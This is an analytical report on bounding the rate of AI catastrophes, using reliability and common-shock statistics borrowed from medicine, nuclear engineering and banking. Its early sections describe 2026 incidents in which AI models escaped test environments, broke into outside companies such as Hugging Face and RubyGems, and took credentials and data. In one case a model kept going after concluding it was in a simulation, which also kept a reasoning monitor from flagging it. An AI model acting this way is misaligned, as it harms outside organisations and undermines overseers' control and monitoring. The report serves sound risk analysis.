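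Anthropic started its review two days later in response, and notified Irregular on 27 July. Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July and Google at the end of the month, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Of the three affected organisations in Anthropic's first report, the two it had reached hadn't detected anything. Without the Hugging Face disclosure, the Irregular incidents might have stayed hidden for much longer.

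When detection is correlated in this way, clean records at several companies are weak evidence of safety. Suppose four developers each have one hidden incident and a 5% chance per year of finding it if nobody is looking. The chance that all four report nothing for a year is 0.95^4, or 81%. If one company's disclosure then prompts the others to search, the reports arrive within weeks of each other, and an old problem looks like a sudden increase in incidents.

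Search methods can also have shared weaknesses. Anthropic found that one type of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. The search of 481 million transcripts picked up all four known incidents, but Anthropic already knew what those looked like, so this is only limited evidence that the search would catch other kinds.

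Developers knew about some incidents without disclosing them. Google confirmed its May incidents only on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal reported them. It told the Guardian that it hadn't considered disclosure necessary because its models had done no damage. If other companies use the same standard, public records will include too few mild incidents, and the typical incident will look worse than it is.

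Severity doesn't explain every gap. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed its agents' takeover of a German wiki only after Reuters had revealed it. The link between OpenAI's agents and a May attack on RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, also came from outside researchers. Willison (2026) writes in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* that if OpenAI never told RubyGems, it either couldn't identify the attack from its own logs or knew and chose not to say. Better searches would help with the first problem and reporting duties with the second, so an analyst correcting for missing incidents needs to estimate undetected and withheld incidents separately.

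### Same exposure, different responses

The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Google says that Gemini stopped in all three of its incidents, and Anthropic's internal research model also stopped. Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company in all four runs but carried on. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing its package would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then concluded again that it was in a simulation.

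Irregular doesn't think the incident reveals much about any particular model, because the main target was so poorly protected that most frontier models could break in easily. But the models may still have differed in how willing they were to continue. Anthropic initially described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September it had concluded that its models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, although it still believed that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. An incident can therefore require both a shared cause in the test environment and a separate cause in the model.

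A single run doesn't reliably show how a model usually behaves. When Anthropic reran its internal research model from points in the original transcript, the model continued the attack in most cases, so the original stop may have been luck. Gemini stopped all three times, but that isn't strong evidence either, since a model that stops only half the time would still stop three times in a row one time in eight.

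Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Differences of this size would greatly change the joint rate. Suppose a shared fault exposes one model at each of four developers, and the models then respond independently. All four would cause harm 41% of the time if each had an 80% chance of doing so, but less than 1% of the time if each had a 30% chance.

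### Causes and developers

The table below includes a case if a named developer's model, during training or testing in 2026, reached the open internet against its testers' intentions or took unauthorised action against outside people or systems. The developer or the tester must also have confirmed it publicly. Severity has four levels, all far below any threshold for a catastrophe:

- 1: the model reached the internet but took no action against outsiders
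- 2: it acted against outside people or systems, but investigators found no resulting harm
- 3: it entered an outside organisation's systems
- 4: it also took or changed data, or disrupted a service

The Irregular and AISI cases have separate rows because, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains, internet access was accidental in one and deliberate in the other. The Irish Times links the Hugging Face break-in to Irregular as well, but OpenAI says it happened in internal tests and was separate from the Irregular incident. In the Hugging Face break-in, models exploited previously unknown flaws to get out of their test environment, and took credentials and some private data.

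During the RubyGems attack, a flood of malicious packages forced the site to suspend new sign-ups for several days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*. Bueno Rebolledo, Thomas and Dey report in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say* that OpenAI confirmed its agents had used the site but described their tasks as benign.

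In the mildest case, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got out of an AISI test environment that the security firm Frontier Security was using. Bloomberg's *China's top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say* reports that the model didn't try to breach other companies' sites.

| Cause | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | Google | Moonshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental internet access in Irregular's tests | 4 incidents (severity 3–4) | 1 incident (severity 3 or 4) | 1 incident (severity 4) | 3 incidents (severity 3) | – |
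| Deliberate internet access with unclear limits in AISI's test | 9 runs (severity 2) | 1 run (severity 2) | – | – | – |
| Escape from OpenAI's internal tests, Hugging Face | – | 1 incident (severity 4) | – | – | – |
| OpenAI agents' attack on RubyGems | – | 1 incident (severity 4) | – | – | – |
| OpenAI agents' takeover of a German wiki | – | 1 incident (severity 4) | – | – | – |
| Faulty test environment used by Frontier Security | – | – | – | – | 1 incident (severity 1) |

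Two of the six causes affected more than one developer, and those two account for 11 of the 15 incidents if the AISI case counts once for each developer. Shared causes are therefore a third of the causes but nearly three-quarters of the incidents. Counting OpenAI's last two cases as one would also change the figures. That may be justified, because Infosecurity Magazine reports that the RubyGems agents accessed 49 of the same files as the wiki agents.

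The total depends on which incidents are counted. By early August, a public tracker called Felony Bench listed seven incidents each for Anthropic and OpenAI and one for Meta, according to StartupCafe's *Un model de inteligență artificială chinezesc a scăpat dintr-un mediu de testare*.

The table also leaves out any developers that ran the faulty tests without an incident. Irregular hasn't published how many of its customers ran them. If only these four did, the error led to a break-in at every developer it affected, but if eight did, it led to one at half of them. Modeling shared shocks requires that proportion, which can't be calculated from the public record.

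## What an absence of catastrophes can bound

Nobody has recorded an AI catastrophe that meets the thresholds in the first section. This is evidence against very high rates, which would probably have produced a catastrophe by now, but it doesn't show that the rate is zero. The rates an analyst can rule out depend on whether developers fail independently and on how the risk has changed over the years.

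### The rule of three

Suppose every developer has the same constant rate λ and all failures are independent. With n developers over T years, the Poisson formula puts the chance of no catastrophes at e^(−λnT). Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

e^(−λnT) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20) / (nT) ≈ 3 / (nT)

The rule of three gets its name from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. Doctors use it to estimate the maximum risk of complications they haven't seen yet. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives this maximum as 3/n after n patients without a complication, provided n is above 30. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the classic warning that zero observed events do not imply zero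 risk.

Five developers operating for four years, roughly the time since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, make 20 developer-years. The upper bound is therefore 0.15 catastrophes per developer-year, or 0.75 a year across the industry. If the true rates were that high, there would have been only a 5% chance of no catastrophe so far. But the record is also consistent with any lower rate, even one in a million.

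The bound falls slowly, since five developers would need 60 years without a catastrophe to bring it down to 1% per developer-year, and 600 to bring it down to 0.1%. Testers can collect evidence much faster. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, calculates that 29 trials without a failure are enough to bound the failure probability below 10%, 299 below 1%, and 2,995 below 0.1%. This assumes that the trials are independent and match the conditions in which the system will be used.

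An upper bound is also a poor estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several rule-of-three bounds compounds their pessimism. For example, an analyst who bounds each of five developers separately from its own four years gets 0.75 catastrophes a year for each. These add up to 3.75 a year for the industry, five times the bound from the pooled record.

### How far the prior moves the answer

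A Bayesian analyst starts from a prior, and the gamma distribution is a convenient choice for an unknown rate. Its parameters, α and β, work as if the analyst had already seen α catastrophes in β developer-years, so the average rate is α/β. After E more developer-years without a catastrophe, the posterior is a gamma distribution with parameters α and β + E, and the average falls to α/(β + E).

The table compares four priors applied to the same 20 developer-years without a catastrophe, still assuming independence. The first two are standard choices for representing no prior knowledge, and the other two represent an optimist's and a pessimist's views.

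| Prior | α | β | Average rate before | Average rate after | 95% upper limit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat (all rates equally likely) | 1 | 0 | None | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Jeffreys (favours low rates) | 0.5 | 0 | None | 0.025 | 0.096 |
| Optimist | 1 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.025 |
| Pessimist | 2 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.067 | 0.16 |

The flat prior reproduces the rule of three, which may be why it looks neutral. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) uses this prior to estimate how often a car's lane-keeping fails. After 2,000 hours without a failure, the mean estimate is one failure per 2,000 hours. The Jeffreys prior, which can be considered just as neutral, halves that estimate.

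The pessimist's average falls by two-thirds, and the optimist's by only a sixth. Twenty developer-years without a catastrophe are strong evidence against a rate of 0.2, but they barely help distinguish a rate of one in a thousand from one in a million, because either rate would make such a record almost certain. The optimist's low final estimate therefore comes mostly from the prior.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new X-ray contrast agent that caused no serious reactions in its first 167 patients. The old agent caused them in 0.15% of patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new agent, while supposedly neutral priors give anything from almost zero to 1.8%. A prior based on the old agent gives an upper bound of 0.11% and an average of 0.022%.

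Winkler and colleagues argue that analysts should be candid about what they know instead of deliberately pessimistic, because pessimism at one step can cause overconfidence at the next. Their example is Smith's newborn daughter, the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her chance of having the disorder was 1.8% if they used a rule-of-three bound as the false-alarm rate, but 5.3% if they used their best estimate, which was lower.

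This advice is harder to follow for AI because there is no older technology with a known catastrophe rate to use in place of the old contrast agent. The prior has to come largely from expert judgement or from less severe incidents. Banks have a similar problem with groups of borrowers who have never defaulted.

Conservative Bayesian inference is a method for analysts who can justify only part of a prior. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), which applies it to self-driving cars, gives the example of an assessor who is 80% confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand but will commit to nothing more. The method uses whichever prior consistent with such a belief gives the most pessimistic answer.

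Suppose an analyst is 80% confident that the per-developer rate is at most 0.01 and wants to test whether it is at most 0.1. The most pessimistic prior puts 80% on exactly 0.01 and the other 20% just above 0.1. After 20 clean developer-years, confidence that the rate is at most 0.1 rises to 96%. For a bound of 0.02, the most pessimistic prior puts the 20% just above 0.02 instead, and the same record raises confidence only to 83%.

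### Adding a common shock

All these figures treat 20 developer-years as 20 independent trials. To drop that assumption, suppose that idiosyncratic catastrophes occur at rate a at each developer, and that common shocks, each of which causes a catastrophe at every developer, occur at rate c. *Modeling Common Cause Failure in Dynamic PRA* (2024) describes a model by Atwood, developed for machinery, that includes both kinds of event, the second under the name "lethal shocks". Atwood's model also includes shocks that affect only some units, which the next section covers.

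A clean record requires T years without a common shock and T years without an idiosyncratic catastrophe at any of the n developers:

P(no catastrophes) = e^(−cT) × (e^(−aT))^n = e^(−(c + na)T)

The rates c and a appear only in the sum c + na, which is the industry-wide rate. A clean record of T years bounds that sum at 3/T, or 0.75 a year after four years, but c and a are not separately identifiable from this kind of data, so we can't tell how much of the rate comes from common shocks. For example, a common-shock rate of 0.5 with an idiosyncratic rate of 0.05 fits that record exactly as well as no common shocks and an idiosyncratic rate of 0.15.

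Each developer's own rate is a + c, so the bound on it depends on how much of the risk is shared. The table shows this bound for five developers over four years.

| Share of each developer's rate due to common shocks | Equivalent independent developer-years | Bound on per-developer rate | Bound on common-shock rate | Bound on industry-wide rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.75 |
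| 10% | 18.4 | 0.16 | 0.016 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 12 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 5.6 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The second column is the effective sample size, the number of independent developer-years that would provide the same information. If common shocks account for half of a per-developer rate r, they cause 0.5r catastrophic occasions a year, and separate failures at the five developers cause another 2.5r. That makes 3r a year, or 12r over four years, the same as 12 independent developer-years would produce.

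The analyst has to supply the share in the first column from other evidence. Assuming a share of 10% gives a bound on common shocks of 0.016 a year, but the bound is that low almost entirely because of the assumption. Without it, the bound is 0.75 a year. The prior for conservative Bayesian inference has the same problem. If all causes are shared, the analyst who started 80% confident that the per-developer rate is at most 0.01 ends up 85% confident that it is at most 0.1, instead of 96%.

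Adding developers therefore does not replace adding years. With 50 developers instead of five, four years without a catastrophe would lower the bound on separate failures from 0.15 to 0.015 per developer-year. The bound on common shocks would still be 0.75 per year, because developers who share a fault do not provide independent observations of it. Lowering that bound to 0.01 per year would take 300 years without a catastrophe, however many developers there were.

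Analysts can learn more from the record by splitting it by cause. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* recommends this where engineers can identify the common causes in a design, and estimates a separate failure rate for each. An AI analyst could do the same for each coupling factor, counting only the time developers used it. For example, a chip introduced a year ago provides only one year of evidence about its faults, even if the full record covers four. The framework also notes that the strength of dependence is hard to estimate when failures are rare.

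Dependence between runs over time can also make a clean record weaker evidence, even for a single developer. Suppose a system fails in 10% of its runs. If the runs are independent, it has about a one in 38,000 chance of completing 100 in a row without failing. But if its failures come in unbroken stretches of many thousands of runs, the chance is close to 90%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives several reasons why failures might cluster, such as a car driving into bad weather or an error that corrupts a program's internal state.

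Assuming independence is sometimes harmless and sometimes badly optimistic. An assessor who doubts independence and starts with too little confidence in the system will eventually become less confident as clean runs accumulate, because a very long clean record also fits a system whose failures are clustered elsewhere. Dormant flaws, such as one that appears only in week-long tasks, have this pattern.

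### When the rate rises

Statisticians call the sum of a changing rate's values over time the cumulative hazard. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses it to model irreversible loss of human control over AI. A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of losing control that year of 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%.

With 95% confidence, a clean record bounds the cumulative hazard at about 3, however the risk varied over time. This limit is loose. The same paper cites an example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, with a 75% probability of losing control during a period of full-speed AI development, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of only 1.386. Humanity would have a 25% chance of getting through such a period, so a clean record at the end of it couldn't rule out that hazard with 95% confidence.

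Suppose the industry-wide rate has doubled every year and is now r. It was r/2 last year, r/4 the year before and r/8 the year before that, so the cumulative hazard over four years is

r × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8) = 1.875r

Four past years then count as 1.875 years at the present rate, so the industry-wide bound rises from 0.75 to 1.6 a year (3/1.875). The table compares other rates of change.

| Change in risk each year | Four clean years count as | Industry-wide bound for the present year |
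|---|---|---|
| Halves | 15 years | 0.2 |
| Stays constant | 4 years | 0.75 |
| Doubles | 1.875 years | 1.6 |
| Grows tenfold | 1.11 years | 2.7 |

At 1.6 catastrophes a year, the chance of at least one within a year is about 80%, so the bound excludes very little. A longer clean record would barely lower it. If risk has always doubled every year, even an infinitely long clean record would count as only two years at the present rate, and the bound could never fall below 1.5. One more doubling would raise the bound for next year from 1.6 to 3.2.

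As with common shocks, an analyst can't estimate the rate of change from the clean record and has to take it from elsewhere. The evidence from 2026 mostly concerns capabilities. METR, the evaluation organisation, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

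Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's overall range as 1.3 to 3 times. The index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Anthropic also removed from the published version most of the evidence METR considered most useful, and METR studied only one developer.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), wrote that the speed of progress determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase. Better safeguards could offset some of the added risk, so danger need not rise as fast as capabilities. If each year of progress at the old pace doubled the risk, the past year would have quadrupled it. Four years without a catastrophe would then count as 1.44 years at the present rate, and the upper bound would be 2.1 catastrophes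 a year.

The log of AI-assisted cyberattacks described in the first section gives the same result. It lists 289 attacks from 2023 to mid-November 2026, or about 1.4 years of attacks at the 2026 pace. But catastrophes need not increase in proportion to ordinary attacks, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

### Fixes and new versions

Risk can also fall, because engineers fix what goes wrong. Reliability-growth models describe this process. In a well-known version by Goel and Okumoto, a program starts with an expected N defects and the expected number of failures by time t is

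N × (1 − e^(−bt))

where b measures how quickly defects come to light. With ten defects and b equal to 0.5 a year, the failure rate starts at five a year and falls to about 0.7 after four years.

An analyst can estimate N and b only from observed failures. After zero catastrophes, the best-fitting number of defects is zero, which is not credible. The models also make assumptions that suit AI poorly. *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models* (2025) lists two common assumptions, that the number of defects is finite and that reliability only grows. It notes that such models have trouble with software that changes daily or weekly, since an update can add defects as well as remove them.

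In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) say that retraining an AI model or tightening its permissions can count as a repair. They looked for improvement in 479 cases of test cars leaving self-driving mode in California between December 2017 and November 2019. The rate per mile fell clearly for Cruise and Pony AI but not for Zoox. Waymo's rate appeared to fall by about 2% a month, but its monthly counts varied about twice as much as a Poisson process would predict. After correcting for this, Pan and colleagues could no longer distinguish Waymo's improvement from no change. An analyst with no catastrophes to study is therefore unlikely to be able to show that fixes have worked, since even two years of repeated failures can leave the trend at one company unclear.

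Evidence from old versions of a model may not apply to new ones. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires test evidence to come from the same version of the software, and describes reusing evidence from earlier versions of a machine-learning component as probably infeasible because nobody can explain the models well enough. If every developer released a new model three months ago, this rule leaves only a quarter of a year of exposure. The industry-wide bound would then be 12 catastrophes a year, which is too high to be useful.

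At the other extreme, an analyst who believes that each new version is no worse than the last can use the whole record as evidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) surveys work that uses such assumptions to carry evidence from one version to the next. These assumptions are easier to defend for a car that gets a better brake controller than for an AI model that gains new abilities, because those abilities may create ways to cause a catastrophe.

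*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives partial weight to earlier evidence when self-driving cars move to a new environment. If an analyst similarly gives the 3.75 years before the new models a weight of one-fifth, those years count as 0.75 years. Adding the 0.25 years since the release makes one year in total, so the industry-wide bound is 3 a year. The bound depends heavily on the weight, which is a matter of judgement.

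The right weight for old evidence may also differ between causes. A new model can make evidence about its predecessor's behaviour nearly useless, while evidence about the chips it runs on stays valid. Evidence about a shared part therefore sometimes stays useful longer than evidence about any one company's model, though the part could still have a flaw that appears only under conditions the new model creates.

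### Catastrophes that would leave no one to count them

Another objection to relying on a clean record is that nobody would be left to record a catastrophe that killed everyone, so every observer finds a history without one. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this leads people to underestimate the most destructive risks. "Anthropic" here refers to the conditions needed for human observers to exist, not to the company.

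In the basic model of Ćirković and colleagues, a catastrophe occurs with probability P in some past period, and humanity survives it with probability Q. Given that humans exist today, the probability that the catastrophe occurred is PQ/(1 − P + PQ). If P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, this is one in 11, so the true probability is 5.5 times what survivors would infer from their history. The factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history provides no reliable estimate of the probability of events that would certainly kill everyone. Tegmark and Bostrom had likewise argued in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* that Earth's long survival gives a false sense of security. They instead used the ages of planets and Earth's relatively late formation to derive a bound of one planet-destroying event per billion years.

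Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that survival is itself evidence of a low rate, because a long survival would be unlikely if the rate were high. Survivors should also expect to find fewer past disasters than the true rate implies, and Thomas shows that the two effects cancel.

Suppose humanity has survived 11 periods and finds exactly one eruption in its past. In each period an eruption occurs with probability P, and an eruption kills everyone nine times in ten. Surviving all 11 periods is about 281 times as likely if P is 1/11 as if P is 1/2. Given survival, finding exactly one eruption is about four times as likely under the higher value. Together, the evidence favours the lower value by about 72 to one. An analyst who counted one eruption in 11 periods and ignored survival would get the same ratio.

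Thomas also imagines a Martian who has watched Earth's history from a safe distance. She would have existed whether or not humanity survived, so she can treat its survival as ordinary evidence of a low rate. Humans know the same history and only one further fact, that they are the humans, which Thomas argues has no bearing on how often volcanoes erupt.

This reply depends on the disputed question of how people should reason from the fact that they are one observer among many. Some philosophers hold that people should reason as if they were chosen at random from some group of observers. *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* applies this rule to the Cold War, starting with a 50% probability that the risk of nuclear extinction was high. If the chance of survival was 1% under high risk and 90% under low risk, the fact of survival lowers the probability of high risk to 1.1%. The shadow can return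 under the same rule if there are very many inhabited planets and the group of observers is chosen in a particular way, but an estimate that depends on such choices is not very robust.

Thomas's position seems stronger insofar as it needs fewer of these assumptions. It also matters more for natural risks, which have long records, than for AI. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, so if their survival counts as evidence, the rule of three bounds natural extinction at about one in 67,000 a year. The record for extinction caused by AI is only a few years long. Even if Thomas is entirely right, four years without extinction would bound a constant rate at 0.75 a year, which is hardly more informative than no bound.

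The objection doesn't apply to most AI catastrophes. An event that killed 60 people, or even a million, would leave billions to record it, so Q would be 1 and the correction would disappear. Ordinary survivorship bias is a more practical danger. Suppose an analyst in 2030 picks five developers that are still in business and finds that none has ever had a catastrophe. If a sixth developer closed after causing one, the analyst has missed the only catastrophe. The analyst can avoid this by listing the developers at the start of the period and following all of them to the end.

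## Models of shocks that strike several developers

The common shocks in the previous section strike every developer at once, but many real causes would strike only some. For example, a flaw in a brand of chip used by three of five developers would strike only those three. Shock models treat a cause as an event that arrives at random and strikes some group of developers. The models differ mainly in how they set the chance that a shock strikes each group, and in how much data they need to do so.

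### A rate for every combination

Most of these models descend from one that the statisticians Albert Marshall and Ingram Olkin published in 1967. It gives every possible combination of units its own shock rate. A shock strikes every unit in its combination and no others, and shocks to different combinations arrive independently.

Three developers, A, B and C, have seven combinations. Suppose shocks that strike one developer alone arrive at a rate of 0.01 a year for each of them. A and B rent from the same cloud provider, which adds shocks to that pair at 0.002 a year. A flaw in a method that all three use adds shocks to the trio at 0.001 a year, and the other two pairs have a rate of zero. The three rates from the first section then follow by addition:

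- A's per-developer rate is the sum for every combination that includes A: 0.01 + 0.002 + 0.001 = 0.013. C's is 0.011.
- The industry-wide rate is the sum for all seven combinations, or 0.033.
- The joint rate is the sum for combinations of two or more, or 0.003.

The chance that nobody has a catastrophe in ten years is e^(−0.033 × 10), or 72%.

A shock can strike any of the 2^n − 1 combinations of n developers, and each combination has its own rate. Five developers have 31 combinations (five singles, ten pairs, ten trios, five groups of four and the full set), and ten developers have 1,023. With five developers, a record without catastrophes bounds only the sum of the 31 rates. Even if the industry had a catastrophe every year, it would take 31 years to average one event per rate.

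Karlis (2003), in *ML Estimation for Multivariate Shock Models via an EM Algorithm*, attributes the scarcity of practical methods for fitting these models to numerical complexity. Better algorithms can make fitting easier, but they can't make up for a lack of observed events.

The model also assumes that the past has no effect on future risk, and that developers struck by the same shock fail at the same moment. The second assumption suits a break-in at a cloud provider better than a dormant shared defect. An analyst can still apply the model to a dormant defect by treating its arrival as the shock and counting every later failure from it as part of the same event.

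### The beta factor

Nuclear engineers have long faced the same shortage of data, because safety systems rarely fail and backup pumps or generators rarely fail together. Their simplest solution replaces the 31 rates with two numbers, each unit's total failure rate λ and the beta factor β, which is the share of those failures that come from shared causes:

rate of shocks that strike every unit = βλ

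rate of separate failures at each unit = (1 − β)λ

The middle row of the first section's table, where a common fault accounts for a tenth of each developer's risk, is a beta factor model with β equal to 0.1.

The same calculation works for the safeguards inside one company. Suppose a developer protects a dangerous test with two barriers, a sealed network and a monitor that stops the run if the model gets out. Each barrier fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail with probability 0.01², or 0.0001. With a beta factor of 0.1, the probability is

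0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001 + 0.000081 ≈ 0.0011

A small amount of sharing therefore makes a double failure about 11 times as likely, and nearly all of that probability comes from the shared cause. Adding a third barrier with the same shared weakness would reduce the chance that all the barriers fail by only 7%, whereas an independent third barrier would reduce it a hundredfold. Halving the beta factor to 0.05 would cut the chance of a double failure by 45% without adding a barrier. A developer in this position should usually spend its money on making the barriers less alike, for example by having different teams build them.

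The beta factor model becomes cruder as the number of units grows, because it assumes that every shared event strikes all of them. Suppose five developers each fail at a rate of 0.01 a year, and a tenth of each one's failures are shared with exactly one other developer. The model would wrongly predict that all five fail together once in 1,000 years. It would also put the rate of shared events at 0.001 a year instead of 0.0025, because it takes more events to produce the same number of shared failures when each strikes only two developers.

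### Alpha factors

Alpha factors correct this by recording how many units each event strikes. In a group of n units, α_k is the fraction of failure events that strike exactly k of them:

α_k = (events that strike exactly k units) / (all failure events)

If every pair of developers is equally likely to fail together, every trio is equally likely to, and so on, then the alpha factors and an overall event rate determine all 31 rates for five developers. The factors add up to 1, so the analyst needs only four of them and the overall rate, which makes five numbers instead of 31.

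An alpha factor is a fraction of events, while the beta factor is a fraction of one unit's failures. An event that strikes four units counts once in the first and four times in the second, so

β = (2α₂ + 3α₃ + …) / (α₁ + 2α₂ + 3α₃ + …)

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes these figures for many types of equipment. Its *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures* gives them for failures of running emergency diesel generators in groups of four. About 98.7% of events strike one generator, 0.71% strike two, 0.46% strike three and 0.15% strike all four. The formula then gives a beta factor of about 0.033.

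Engineers combine such ratios with a failure rate for the system they are studying. If four AI developers each had a 1% yearly rate of catastrophe and shared causes to the same degree as the generators, all four would fail from one cause about once in 17,000 years. If their failures were independent, all four would fail in the same year about once in 100 million years.

Borrowing the ratio from another system is the weak step. O'Connor and Mosleh, in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*, list the assumptions behind ratio models, including that the ratio carries over from one system to another, that all units are alike, and that every cause can spread through the whole group. The last two don't hold for AI developers. Anthropic uses Google's TPUs and rents capacity from Microsoft, which also supplies OpenAI, so a fault in TPUs would strike Anthropic and Google, while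 a fault at Microsoft would strike Anthropic and OpenAI.

O'Connor and Mosleh propose a version that treats each coupling factor separately. In their example of three pumps, the first two share a maintenance team and a location, while the first and third share only an installation procedure. For each coupling factor, the model multiplies the share of failures that could spread through it by the chance that such a failure does spread. With the example's invented data, 3.9% of failures are shared between the first two pumps, but only 0.1% between the first and third.

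If applied to AI, the method would assign each pair of developers its own risk of failing together. It would also need much more data, because it relies on a record of failures at individual developers, sorted according to how each could have spread.

### Shocks that go unseen

The binomial failure rate model describes how shared events come to strike different numbers of units. Shocks arrive at rate m, and each shock strikes each unit independently with probability p. The rate of shocks that strike exactly k of n units is

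m × C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing k units from n. Atwood's model, from the previous section, combines these shocks with lethal shocks and separate failures.

With five developers and p equal to 0.1, the chance that a shock strikes none of them is 0.9^5, or 59%. These shocks do not appear in a record of catastrophes. Another 33% strike exactly one developer, so they look like idiosyncratic events unless investigators trace the cause. Only 8% strike two or more developers, the first point at which an outsider would suspect a shared cause.

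An analyst who sees one shared catastrophe in four years therefore can't tell how often shocks arrive without knowing p. The table shows three combinations of shock rate and p that would each produce an average of one visible shared catastrophe every four years.

| Chance that a shock strikes each developer | Shocks per year | A shock strikes all five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.1 | Once in 33,000 years |
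| 0.5 | 0.31 | Once in 104 years |
| 1 | 0.25 | Once in 4 years |

The number of developers that an event strikes helps to distinguish these cases. If p is 0.1, about 89% of visible shared events strike exactly two developers, and very few strike four. Irregular's error struck four, but Irregular hasn't published how many developers ran the faulty tests. If exactly five did, that result would be about 35 times as likely with p at 0.5 as with p at 0.1. But if 20 did, the natural estimate of p would be 4/20, or 0.2.

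Near misses can reveal some of the unseen shocks. If a tester discovers that a faulty setting reached five developers and harmed none of them, the analyst can record one shock and five cases in which it did no harm. Such reports provide information about both m and p that catastrophe counts alone can't provide until catastrophes are common.

### Rare strong shocks and frequent weak ones

Real developers face several types of shock, which differ in how often they occur and which developers they are likely to strike. Lindskog and McNeil (2003), in *Common Poisson Shock Models*, built a general framework for such shocks for insurers and banks. Shocks of each type e arrive as a separate Poisson process with rate m_e and strike unit j with probability p_{j,e}. A unit's failure rate is the sum of m_e × p_{j,e} over all types. For a bank, a global recession might threaten every borrower, a slump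 in one industry might threaten only the companies in it, and bad management might threaten only one company. The AI equivalents would be flaws in training methods that every developer uses, faults in one family of chips, and mistakes by a single developer.

Lindskog and McNeil prove that this framework is equivalent to a Marshall-Olkin model if one counts only the shocks that cause a loss. The analyst can calculate the rate for each combination of developers from a shorter list of numbers, which engineers can discuss one at a time.

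In these models, developers' failures also can't be independent if shocks strike more than one developer on average. Suppose a type of shock strikes each of five developers with a probability of 25%. Each shock then strikes 1.25 developers on average, so some shocks must strike at least two.

A developer's failure rate can be the same whether shocks are frequent and weak or rare and strong. In the table below, shocks cause all failures, and each developer has a failure rate of 0.01 a year.

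| Chance that a shock strikes each developer | Shocks per year | At least one developer fails (per year) | Two or more fail (per year) | All five fail (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.041 | 0.008 | 0.000001 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.019 | 0.016 | 0.0006 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Lindskog and McNeil found the same effect in a simulated portfolio of 100,000 companies, of which about 1,250 would default in an average year. Without common shocks, only one year in 100 had more than 1,331 defaults. When common shocks caused every default, that figure rose to 2,948. In another set of simulations, common shocks caused 60% of defaults throughout. Making those shocks eight times rarer and eight times more damaging raised the number of defaults exceeded in one year in 100 from 1,972 to 3,898.

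They advise analysts who are in doubt to assume that shocks are rare and strong, which is the cautious choice for a bank worried about many defaults at once. This advice suits an AI analyst only for some purposes, because the assumption is pessimistic about the chance that all five developers fail but optimistic about the industry-wide rate, which it reduces from 0.041 to 0.01. The joint rate is highest at intermediate values of p, a little below 0.5.

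The table also assumes that a shock, once it arrives, strikes each developer independently. A shock might instead strike all of them or none, as when they share a security hole that only a skilled attacker can exploit. If one attacker in ten is skilled, each developer still has a 10% chance of being struck, but the chance that all five are struck rises from one in 100,000 to one in ten.

When one shock causes losses at several developers, the sizes of those losses may also be linked. In an example of windstorms in France and Germany, Lindskog and McNeil found that a moderate link between the sizes of the two countries' losses increased the most extreme totals even more than the common shocks did. An insurer that models only how often AI developers fail together would miss this effect.

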